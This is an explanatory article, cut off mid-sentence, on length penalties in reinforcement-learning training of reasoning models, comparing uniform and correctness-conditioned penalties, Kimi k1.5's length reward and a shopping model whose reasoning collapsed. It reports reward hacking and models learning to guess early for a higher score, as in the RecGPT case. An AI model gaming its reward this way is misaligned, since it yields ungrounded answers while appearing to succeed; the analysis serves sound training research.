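# Length and compute penalties that depend on whether a reasoning model's answer is correct

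## How reasoning models are rewarded and why their answers grow long

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought and measure its length in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Developers build such models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score depends only on the final answer, chains of thought tend to grow, often well past the point where the extra text helps. Many developers therefore subtract a length penalty from the score. They then have to decide whether wrong answers should get the same penalty as right ones. The choice matters because a model penalized for length on every answer can raise its score by guessing early.

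### The correctness reward

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, describes the usual setup. Given a problem x, the model produces a chain of thought z and then an answer y. A verifier compares y with the known answer y* and returns a reward r of 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the average reward.

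The verifier can take several forms. For programming problems, it runs the code against test cases. Where a correct answer can be written in many ways, the Kimi team trained a separate model to judge whether the answer matches. For mathematics, the Chinese company DeepSeek required the final result in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes that system, which also gives an equally weighted format reward for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags. In the *Nature* version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues stress that the reward puts no constraint on the reasoning itself. A correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 300 tokens or 30,000.

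### One training step

In each training step, the current model writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same problem. The rollouts for one problem form a group. The verifier scores every rollout, and the trainer computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better it scored than some baseline. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjusted model writes the next batch.

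Most of the work on length penalties uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the group itself. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of four in which two rollouts are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects once length enters the reward.)

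Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group. If all four rollouts also earn a format point, the rewards become 2, 2, 1 and 1, but the advantages do not change. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so training reinforces a needless re-check in a correct response as much as the step that found the answer.

A group's pass rate is the share of its rollouts that are correct, here 0.5. At a pass rate of 0 or 1, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from the group. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that such a group still takes as much compute to generate as any other.

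DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, over 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, for a total of 512 responses. For the first 8,200 steps, each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, so a step generated at most about 16.8 million tokens. DeepSeek then doubled the token limit.

### Why the responses lengthen

Over that run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response also grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length. This probably happened because an extra check doesn't lower the reward and occasionally catches an error, which raises the reward from 0 to 1. Responses with such checks are therefore correct slightly more often, so the update makes checking more common.

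*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument. In the paper's setup, solving a problem takes K successful steps. At each moment the model can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability p, write idle text, or stop. Its reward is 1 if it has K successes when it stops. Suppose K = 1 and p = 0.5. The chance of success is 0.75 after two attempts, 0.94 after four and 0.996 after eight. The gain from continuing shrinks but never reaches zero, so if there is no penalty on tokens, the model never gains by stopping.

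Zhai and colleagues conclude that when the reward does not depend on length, no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal. This is too strong as a theorem, because a model that could recognise its K-th success could stop there and would succeed every time, after K/p attempts on average. The result holds only if the model cannot be sure whether it is right, which is generally true of hard problems. Even a model that could be sure would lose no reward by continuing, so the reward does not encourage brevity in that case. In practice, the token limit keeps responses finite.

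The argument covers problems on which further work might help, but responses also lengthen on problems that the model already solves every time. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, collected questions on which every rollout was correct at the start of training. Such groups have zero advantage, so they do not themselves push length up or down, yet average length rose on both training and held-out questions of this kind. Wu and colleagues also counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often open a new stretch of reasoning, and found that they increased on both easy and hard problems. They infer that habits rewarded on hard questions carry over to easy ones because the same weights serve both. The parallel increases are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Length on the same easy questions also rose when they fine-tuned the base model on examples,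 without any reward, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of longer answers.

Some of the growth comes from how trainers combine the training signal across tokens. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters and saw the same expansion on questions it already answered correctly, which they call "length inertia". In the first stage they summed the signal over all tokens, so a long correct response changed the weights more than a short one. In a comparison on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, dividing by response length kept lengths flat. Summing cannot be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues' GRPO objective already divides by length and their responses still grew. Tang and colleagues also compared token limits of 16,000 and 32,000 on the smaller model. The higher limit produced responses nearly twice as long, with a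 marginal gain in reward.

Responses do not always grow longer during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median response length fell during training for two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and suggests that shorter responses may have helped them finish within the token budget. A tight token budget acts as a crude length penalty.

### Overthinking and its cost

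Researchers usually call unneeded reasoning overthinking. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, use the term for long, redundant output that makes a model more expensive to run and worse to use. One measure they describe, outcome efficiency, is the fraction of a response's tokens that the model needs to first reach the correct answer. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the reasoning model Qwen3-4B wrote 853 tokens when asked whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length first, wrote 13. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 also overthinks simpler questions.

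Zhai and colleagues measured the waste more systematically. They split 1,880 correct responses from four 2025 models into steps, cut each response off after every step in turn, and made the model answer immediately from what it had written so far. They counted every step after the earliest cut that gave the right answer as redundant. By this measure, 61% to 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and on which of two mathematics benchmarks was used. Even on the hardest problems, 46% to 85% were redundant. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, had to answer from the same fragments, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%.

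These figures probably overstate how much reasoning a trainer could safely remove. The method cuts each solution at the earliest point where the model gives the right answer, but the model may have guessed correctly there, or may have been able to answer without any reasoning. The measure also excludes every problem the model got wrong. Finding the cut requires checking against the correct answer, which the model does not have while it is solving the problem.

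Comparisons between whole responses give a steadier picture. Tang and colleagues trained their model to work at three levels of effort:

| Effort level | Average tokens | AIME 2026 accuracy | HMMT February 2026 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

HMMT is a university-run contest, and it was harder for the model. The first 6,000 or so extra tokens added more than twenty points on both contests. The next 13,000 added 0.6 points on AIME and 4.3 on HMMT. On AIME problems that Tang and colleagues' model and four other 2026 models all solved, Tang and colleagues' model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half of what the others used. They achieved this without a length penalty, partly by retraining the model on the shortest correct responses.

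*DARTS* (2026) finds that on some prompts the long rollouts are correct and the short ones fail through superficial errors or premature conclusions, while other prompts can be answered correctly in brief. Statistics pooled across prompts hide this difference. When Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's responses by length, accuracy fell from 93% among fairly short responses to 44% in the longest tenth. But harder problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, so the drop does not show that length caused the errors.

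Long answers mainly make training slower. A model writes its tokens one after another, and in the common synchronous setup each update waits for the slowest rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for each training step. In their own tests, which used shorter responses, it took 49%, rising to 58% with long chains of thought. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating one batch with a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. In experiments for *TAILROLL* (2026), doubling the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens more than tripled the time for a full training step on a 14-billion-parameter model, from 976 to 3,135 seconds. At the higher limit, a tenth of the responses ran to nearly the maximum.

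Once a reasoning model is deployed, the developer or the customer pays for every token and the user waits for it. Falling prices offset part of the expense, but by different amounts on different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME.

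### Penalties on length

The direct remedy is to put length into the reward. Write r for the correctness reward (1 or 0), ℓ for the length of the response, f(ℓ) for some function that rises with length, and λ for a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. A **uniform penalty** charges every response, right or wrong:

R = r − λ·f(ℓ)

Zhai and colleagues recommend a penalty of this kind in its simplest form, with f(ℓ) equal to the length itself. A **correct-only penalty** charges correct responses and gives all wrong ones the same reward, here zero:

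R = r·(1 − λ·f(ℓ))

Suppose f(ℓ) is the length divided by 10,000 and λ is 0.5. A correct response of 2,000 tokens earns 0.9 under either formula, and a correct response of 8,000 tokens earns 0.6. Wrong responses of those lengths earn −0.1 and −0.4 under the uniform penalty, but both earn 0 under the correct-only penalty.

Some designs penalize only correct answers by subtracting a length term only when r = 1. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the response grows relative to the group's average length. When the reward is 0 or 1, this also penalizes only correct answers, because a reward of 0 stays 0 whatever the factor is.

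Both formulas leave out designs that treat wrong answers by a length rule of their own. The wider class is the **correctness-conditioned penalty**, any term for length or other computation whose size or direction depends on whether the answer is correct:

R = r − λ·g(c, r), where g(c, 1) and g(c, 0) are different functions of c

Here c can be the length or another measure of resource use, such as the number of calls to an outside tool. Setting g(c, 0) to zero gives the correct-only penalty. The length term in *Kimi k1.5* belongs to the wider class but is not correct-only, because it can also penalize wrong responses. It rewards short correct responses and penalizes long correct ones, but it never rewards wrong responses for being short.

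## Penalising every answer: why the model learns to guess early

Under a uniform length penalty, further reasoning increases the expected reward only if the gain from a higher chance of a correct answer exceeds the penalty for the added length. On hard problems, the gain is often too small. A quick guess then gets a higher reward on average than a serious attempt, so training makes guessing more common.

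### The stopping rule

Suppose a model partway through a problem can either answer now or keep thinking. If it answers now, it is right with probability p₁ and its response has length L₁. If it keeps thinking, it is right with probability p₂ and its response has length L₂. Both lengths are shares of the token limit. Let w be the penalty on a response that fills the limit, and let r be the correctness reward, as before.

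The uniform reward is r − wL. Answering now earns p₁ − wL₁ on average, and thinking on earns p₂ − wL₂. Thinking on is therefore better only if

p₂ − p₁ > w(L₂ − L₁)

The correct-only reward is r(1 − wL), which makes thinking on better only if

p₂(1 − wL₂) > p₁(1 − wL₁)

Under the uniform penalty, a longer response earns more reward on average only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by a certain number of percentage points, which depends on the response lengths but not on the problem's difficulty. Under the correct-only penalty, the chance has to rise by a certain proportion instead, so when a guess is very unlikely to be right, a gain of very few points is enough.

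Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, use the uniform reward to train a small add-on that decides when to cut a model's chain of thought short. Their reward is accuracy minus λ times the number of tokens, and they interpret λ as the increase in confidence needed to justify one more token. At λ = 0.0001, one of the values they used, another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Because the model can stop after any later step as well, their full rule looks further ahead:

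V(now) = max{ A(now), E[V(next) − λ · tokens in the next step] }

Here A is the accuracy of an answer given now, V is the best expected reward from this point on, and E is the average over possible next steps. A step that does not help by itself can still be worth the tokens it uses if it leads to one that does.

During training, some of the model's rollouts stop early and others continue. The updates favour whichever kind gets more reward on average, without the model calculating any of this.

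### A hard problem

Take w = 0.3 and a problem on which an immediate guess is right 5% of the time and long reasoning 20% of the time. The guess uses 5% of the token limit and the long attempt 85%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, that is about 410 tokens against 6,960. (The weight and the limit match a uniform-penalty run by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, which ended in collapse.)

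| | Guess now | Think on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average uniform reward | 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.85 = −0.055 |
| Average correct-only reward | 0.05 × (1 − 0.015) = 0.049 | 0.20 × (1 − 0.255) = 0.149 |

Long reasoning is four times as likely to succeed as guessing, but guessing still has the higher expected reward under the uniform penalty, because the extra length lowers the expected reward by 0.24 while the extra accuracy raises it by only 0.15. When only correct answers are penalised, long reasoning has three times the expected reward of guessing.

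The same thing happens inside a group. Suppose 40 rollouts include 20 guesses, one of them correct, and 20 long attempts, four of them correct. Under the uniform reward, the group's mean is −0.01. Each long success scores 0.745, but each of the 16 long failures scores −0.255, while the 19 failed guesses score −0.015 each, barely below the mean. The differences from the mean add up to −0.9 for the long attempts and +0.9 for the guesses, so on balance the update favours guessing, even though four of the five correct answers came from long attempts. Under the correct-only reward, the totals are about +1.0 for the long attempts and −1.0 for the guesses.

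The two penalties differ most on hard problems. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing right. At these lengths, long reasoning earns a higher expected reward than guessing if it succeeds more than 29% of the time under the uniform penalty, or more than 6.6% under the correct-only penalty. If the guess is right half the time, the thresholds are 74% and 66%. The thresholds are equal when the guess is right about 75% of the time, and above that the correct-only penalty is stricter. From that point on, long reasoning would have to succeed more than 98% of the time under either penalty.

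### Groups with no correct answer

When every rollout in a group is wrong, they all get the same correctness reward, so under a uniform length penalty their rewards differ only because of length. Lee and colleagues work through the case of two wrong rollouts, each with a reward of −w times its length. Each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two, which is also the standard deviation. The shorter rollout therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1.

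Both w and the size of the length gap cancel, so a penalty a hundred times weaker produces the same advantages, as does a gap of 10 tokens instead of 5,000. Right and wrong answers in a group with a pass rate of one half also get advantages of ±1. Under a correct-only penalty, both wrong rollouts get a reward of 0, so the group provides no training signal about length.

The same thing happens in larger groups. Four wrong rollouts of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens get advantages of +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60, whatever the value of w. Li and colleagues derive a general formula for the advantage under an additive length term, and w drops out of it whenever every rollout in the group gets the same correctness reward.

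Lee and colleagues also state that the advantage grows without bound as the lengths of the answers in an all-wrong group converge. Their result for two rollouts contradicts this, since the advantage is 1 however much the lengths differ. In a group of 16, it cannot exceed about 3.9. The damage comes from treating a trivial difference in length as seriously as a difference between right and wrong.

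When every rollout in a group is wrong, training can reward only shorter length, so the model learns to give short wrong answers. This can reinforce itself, because the more the model guesses on hard problems, the more often every rollout is wrong. If each of 16 rollouts has a 20% chance of being correct, all 16 are wrong about 3% of the time. If the model has shifted to guesses with a 5% chance, all 16 are wrong about 44% of the time.

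### A shopping model that stopped reasoning

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. Someone who has just bought an electronic device, for example, may want accessories for it. The model's input is a condensed record of the shopper's searches, purchases and other activity, usually 100 to 300 tokens long. During training, it writes a short rationale and then one search query.

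Several queries can be reasonable for the same shopper, so a verifier cannot mark just one as correct. The RecGPT team instead gives each query a quality score between 0 and 1. The score combines how well the query agrees with the one on record, how well the shopper's behavior supports it, and how a separate language model judges it without being shown the rationale's length. Fixed checks also catch what the team calls hard failures, such as an empty query or one that names a product the record does not support.

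The team argues that length alone is ambiguous. A short rationale may mean that the shopper's intent was obvious, or that the model "guessed a popular Query without using the input". A long one may be repetitive, or it may contain a necessary inference from one product category to another. A single length penalty cannot distinguish these cases.

To test this, the team trained the same starting model with six reward designs, all using GRPO. One design subtracted a fixed length penalty regardless of the query's quality, which makes it a uniform penalty for a task with graded answers. At first it seemed to work very well, reaching 72.8% quality with a median of only 6 reasoning tokens, while training on quality alone ended at 73.2% with a median of 62.

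By this stage the model was close to predicting queries directly. At one point its visible reasoning had shrunk to a single token, and the team tested whether that token's content mattered. Deleting it lowered quality by 11 percentage points, but replacing it with a shuffled token changed quality by only 0.2 points. The token mainly marked the switch from reasoning to answering.

Direct prediction can do well here because many cases are easy. In a separate experiment, the team added a full rationale to the input and measured how closely the predicted query's wording matched the recorded one. The rationale raised the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.023 when the shopper's behavior pointed straight to the query, and by about 0.085 when the model had to infer what would follow from a purchase or choose among several possible intents. In terms of the stopping rule, p₂ − p₁ is small in the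 easy cases and much larger in the others.

The penalty kept shortening the model's reasoning after the easy cuts had been made. By the end of training, only 0.2% of outputs contained any explicit reasoning, and quality had fallen to 64.8%, slightly below the starting model's. Hard failures rose to 10.5%.

The final queries scored higher for expression than those from quality-only training (0.806 against 0.764), but much lower for grounding in the shopper's behavior (0.388 against 0.762) and for logic (0.398 against 0.744). The model still wrote fluent search queries, but they no longer followed from the input. This is consistent with guessing, although the team does not report how often the model fell back on popular queries.

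The team's remedy was a quality gate. A rollout is penalised for length only if its query passes the fixed checks and scores above a quality threshold. The group must also contain at least two such rollouts of different lengths. Even then, the penalty applies only to reasoning beyond a set budget, so the model gains nothing by going below it.

Later designs added to the gate one step at a time. The first addition replaced the fixed budget with one for each input, based on the shorter acceptable rollouts for that input. The next adjusted the penalty weight automatically during training. The last changed the reward from a subtraction to a multiplication:

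R = Q · exp(−λC)

Q is the quality score and C is the fraction by which the rationale exceeds its length budget. A rationale twice as long as its budget has C = 1, so with λ = 0.2 it keeps 82% of its score. A short rationale can no longer make up for a poor query, because the multiplier can only lower the quality score. This design also reduces the length penalty when the penalty would rank a clearly worse query above a better one.

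| Reward design | Quality | Hard failures | Outputs with explicit reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Penalty without a gate | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Gate and fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Gate and per-input budget | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| The same, with automatic weight | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
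| The same, with multiplication | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

The team credits the gate with the recovery, but the gate and the one-sided budget were introduced together. A model that gains nothing by going below its budget has little reason to cut its reasoning to zero, with or without a gate, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. The same evaluator supplied the training reward and graded the results, so some of the gains may come from the model fitting that evaluator. The failure of the ungated penalty is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its reward included the same quality score and the score still fell.

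### The case for charging failures too

The best argument for a uniform penalty is that failed attempts use so much compute. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested models on 113 mostly unsolved problems. Failed attempts were longer on average than successful ones for all seven models whose averages they compare. GPT-5.6 Sol Max averaged 39,900 tokens on failures and 18,400 on successes. Since it solved only 13 problems, about 94% of its tokens went into failed attempts. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern among open models, 97% of which used significantly more compute on wrong answers than on right ones.

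Part of this gap reflects harder problems, but the model still uses the extra compute, and a correct-only penalty does not directly discourage that. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, so p₁ and p₂ are both zero, a correct-only penalty gives the same reward for stopping at once as for using the whole token limit, while a uniform penalty favors stopping.

Guessing may even be the right choice if w reflects real costs. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and a full-length response costs 30 cents. Then w should be 0.3, and the long attempt in the hard-problem example loses money. If the response costs one cent, w should be 0.01, and the uniform penalty favors thinking longer because the extra tokens only need to raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.8 percentage points. The penalty becomes a problem when a trainer sets w above what tokens really cost in order to get short responses.

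Ehab and colleagues show that the uniform objective can work well in practice. Their add-on shortened responses by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy. However, they froze the underlying reasoning model, so stopping early could not weaken its ability to reason. In reinforcement learning, the same model reasons and decides when to stop. As guesses replace long attempts, it has fewer chances to learn from long attempts that succeed, and p₂ itself may fall.

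A small weight reduces the risk. In the hard-problem example, the uniform penalty favors continued reasoning as long as w is below about 0.19. On more ordinary problems, even w = 0.3 may do little harm. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 and made it answer immediately. Of the problems it had solved with full reasoning, it solved nearly half with the first quarter of that reasoning and more than 90% with the first three quarters. The last quarter was therefore needed for up to 10% of those correct answers. It took about 600 tokens, since full reasoning averaged 2,391. At w = 0.3 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the penalty for 600 tokens is 2.2 points, so the uniform penalty would usually still favor finishing the reasoning. This estimate leaves out the wrong answers that became right when the reasoning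 was cut short.

A fixed weight small enough to be lenient on hard problems may barely shorten answers to easy ones, as *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper is discussing a penalty on correct answers only, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a penalty on every answer, under which extra length must bring the same gain in points at every level of difficulty.

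*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by penalising every rollout but multiplying the penalty weight by the group's pass rate. The multiplier never falls below 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts. In the group of 40 above, the pass rate is 12.5%, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.0375. Thinking on then loses the model 0.03 and gains it 0.15, so it should continue. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way cut its token use by about half without a significant drop in accuracy. After training, the model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before.

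This is the strongest evidence that a penalty on every answer need not cause guessing, but the test was not demanding. Training lasted only 100 steps, so the experiment could have missed a slow decline. Xiang and colleagues also capped responses at 4,096 tokens or fewer in their evaluation. Peng and colleagues found that the same base model averages 8,301 tokens on AIME 2025 when the limit allows it, so the capped evaluation missed much of what longer reasoning might have added.

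Using a small or scaled weight does not solve the problem of all-wrong groups when the trainer divides by the standard deviation, because every rollout in the group has the same weight and it cancels. Li and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against relying on a small weight. At every weight they tried for an additive length penalty, the model quickly shortened its responses and its task reward suffered. Han and colleagues found that giving a length reward to all answers did worse on both accuracy and length than giving it only to correct ones.

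A trainer could leave all-wrong groups out of the update, but would then lose the savings on problems where the model fails every time. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would keep those savings, and a small w would still have a small effect. Li and colleagues used the division in their runs, so their results do not rule out a uniform penalty without it.

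## Kimi k1.5: rewarding short correct answers and penalising long wrong ones

Moonshot published an early alternative to the uniform penalty in January 2025. *Kimi k1.5* added a length reward that compares each response with the others in its group, to slow the growth in response length during reinforcement learning.

### The formula

For a response of length ℓ, the trainer first computes a score s:

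s = 0.5 − (ℓ − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Here "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. The score s falls from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest, and is zero halfway between the two. A correct response receives s as its length reward. A wrong one receives min(0, s), which is s if s is negative and zero otherwise. If all the responses have the same length, they all receive a length reward of zero.

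The trainer then multiplies the length reward by a weight w and adds it to the correctness reward:

- correct response: R = 1 + w·s
- wrong response: R = w·min(0, s)

The team does not give the value of w. In a group with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the length rewards before weighting are:

| Length | s | Length reward if correct | Length reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
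| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Only correct answers can earn the bonus for being short, but right and wrong answers of the same length receive the same penalty for being long.

Suppose w is 0.2 and the responses of 2,000 and 5,000 tokens are correct. From shortest to longest, the four rewards are 0, 1.05, 0 and 0.9. Kimi's update subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore about −0.49, +0.56, −0.49 and +0.41. Training reinforces both correct responses, but the shorter one somewhat more strongly. If the 5,000-token response had been wrong, its reward would have been −0.1 and its advantage about −0.34, compared with −0.24 for the two shorter wrong responses.

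Every correct answer in a group outscores every wrong one as long as w is below 2, because a correct answer earns at least 1 − 0.5w and a wrong one at most 0. If wrong answers could also earn the bonus, a short one would earn 0.5w, and w would have to stay below 1. Han and colleagues found that rewarding all answers for brevity worked poorly. They think this was because short wrong answers and long correct ones earned similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers. Kimi's reward avoids part of this problem because wrong answers can't earn the bonus. Han and colleagues used a different length reward, though, so their experiment doesn't test Kimi's directly.

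### Guessing on a hard problem

A correct answer can outscore every wrong one and guessing can still pay on average, because long attempts often fail. Take the hard problem from the previous section, on which a quick guess is right 5% of the time and long reasoning 20% of the time. Suppose that the guesses are the shortest responses in the group and the long attempts are the longest. A guess then earns 1 + 0.5w when it is right and nothing when it is wrong. A long attempt earns 1 − 0.5w when it is right and −0.5w when it is wrong, which averages to p₂ − 0.5w. Long reasoning is better only if

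p₂ − 0.5w > p₁(1 + 0.5w)

With these probabilities, w has to be below about 0.29. The table compares Kimi's rule with two variants that use the same score s. One applies s to every answer, and the other applies it only to correct answers.

| Who receives s | Average reward for guessing (w = 0.3) | Average reward for long reasoning (w = 0.3) | Long reasoning is better if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
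| Every answer | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| Correct answers, plus long wrong ones (Kimi) | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.29 |
| Correct answers only | 0.058 | 0.170 | 1.2 |

Withholding the bonus from wrong guesses removes most of the advantage of guessing, but guessing keeps a slight advantage at this weight because the rule penalises long attempts that fail. On this problem, Kimi's rule is much closer to the uniform version than to the correct-only one.

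*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) similarly objects that Kimi's design encourages all responses to be shorter, including wrong ones, and could therefore intensify reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. This objection is right about long wrong answers but overstated for those already shorter than the halfway point, since cutting them further earns no extra reward unless it also makes them correct.

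The Kimi team also reduced the risk by removing questions whose answers a model could guess without reasoning, which lowers p₁. Here w is the reward lost in going from the shortest response in the group to the longest, however far apart they are. If the guess took 3,000 tokens and the long attempt 3,100, the numbers in the table would be the same.

### When every answer is wrong

If all four responses in the worked group are wrong, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5w. The mean is −0.125w, and subtracting it gives each of the three shorter responses an advantage of +0.125w and the longest an advantage of −0.375w. Training therefore makes the three shorter responses more likely and the longest less likely, even though all four are wrong and the formula never gives a positive reward to a wrong answer.

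This is still milder than a uniform penalty, under which wrong answers would receive s itself. The 1,000-token response would then get the highest advantage, at +0.44w, and the 3,000-token response would get −0.06w. Under Kimi's rule those two responses get the same advantage, so the model learns from this group to avoid very long failures but not to prefer the shortest one.

The penalty can keep shortening wrong answers in later groups, because the halfway point moves. Suppose training eliminates the 5,000-token failures and the model now writes wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The halfway point falls from 3,000 to 2,000, and the 3,000-token answer, which previously lost nothing, receives the full −0.5w. On a problem that the model never solves, an answer of any length can be penalised if the others in its group are shorter, so the pressure to shorten disappears only when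 all the responses have the same length.

How much the length reward matters in an all-wrong group depends on the update rule. With w = 0.2, the advantages are +0.025 for each of the three shorter responses and −0.075 for the longest, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in size in the mixed group above. Kimi's own training therefore gives little weight to all-wrong groups when w is small. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns the advantages into +0.58 and −1.73 whatever the value of w. The longest wrong response then has a larger advantage in size than any response in an evenly split group scored on correctness alone. Reproductions of the Kimi reward that use GRPO are therefore not reliable evidence about how the reward behaved in Moonshot's training.

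### How one failure changes the scores of correct answers

The formula takes the shortest and longest lengths from all the responses in the group, including the wrong ones. A single unusual failure can therefore change what the correct answers earn. Consider three correct responses of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens and one wrong response, whose length varies:

| Length of the wrong response | Length reward, 2,000 correct | Length reward, 3,000 correct | Length reward, 4,000 correct | Length reward, wrong response |
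|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | −0.50 |

When the wrong response is a 100-token guess, it becomes the shortest in the group, and the shortest correct answer loses almost all of its bonus. The guess earns nothing, but it lowers the correct answers' average length reward from 0 to −0.24, which narrows the gap between their reward and its own. This helps guessing slightly, in addition to the effect in the hard-problem example.

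A 20,000-token wrong answer has the opposite effect. All three correct answers now count as short and earn a bonus. The difference in reward between the 2,000-token and 4,000-token answers shrinks from 1.0 to 0.11, so there is very little pressure to shorten correct answers. Wrong answers this long are most likely on hard problems, where it may be useful not to discourage long correct answers. But this weaker pressure depends on whether one of the samples happened to be very long, which is a poor measure of how much reasoning the problem needs.

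Taking the reference lengths only from correct responses would avoid both distortions. A group with only one correct answer would then have no range of lengths to compare it with, so the length reward would be zero.

### The delayed start

Moonshot trained on correctness alone at first and then applied a constant length penalty for the rest of the run, because preliminary experiments had shown that the penalty could slow the initial phases of training. The team calls this a gradual warm-up, although the procedure it describes is a single switch. *Kimi k1.5* does not give the step at which the switch happened or show a run with the penalty on throughout, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

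All-wrong groups are one plausible cause, since they are more common early in training. The penalty may also discourage long attempts from which the model would have learned to solve the problem. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (2025) supports this second explanation. It analyses the Kimi reward and finds that the reward tends to suppress the diversity of the model's reasoning early in training.

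Delaying the length penalty helps because the pass rate has risen by the time the penalty begins. It helps less on the hardest problems, which the model may still fail every time after that point. A single starting point for the whole run can't suit every problem, because a length penalty becomes appropriate for some problems long before others.

### The long2short stage

Moonshot also used the length reward in a separate stage called long2short, which aims to make a model write far fewer tokens while keeping as much of a long-reasoning model's ability as possible. The team chose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with a good balance of accuracy and length. It then ran a second phase of reinforcement learning with the length reward and a much lower limit on rollout length.

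The lower limit also penalises length, probably more strongly than the explicit length penalty does. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer counts as wrong, even if it would have been correct a few hundred tokens later. It loses the full correctness reward of 1, whereas the longest correct response in a group receives a reward only w lower than the shortest.

The limit also changes the length reward. In the example with the 20,000-token failure, a 5,000-token limit would cut that response off and reduce the longest length to 5,000. The three correct answers would then receive 0.50, 0.17 and −0.17. The difference between the 2,000-token and 4,000-token answers would be 0.67, six times what it was without the limit. The two measures therefore reinforce each other, so their effects are not simply additive.

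The team compared this stage with three cheaper methods:

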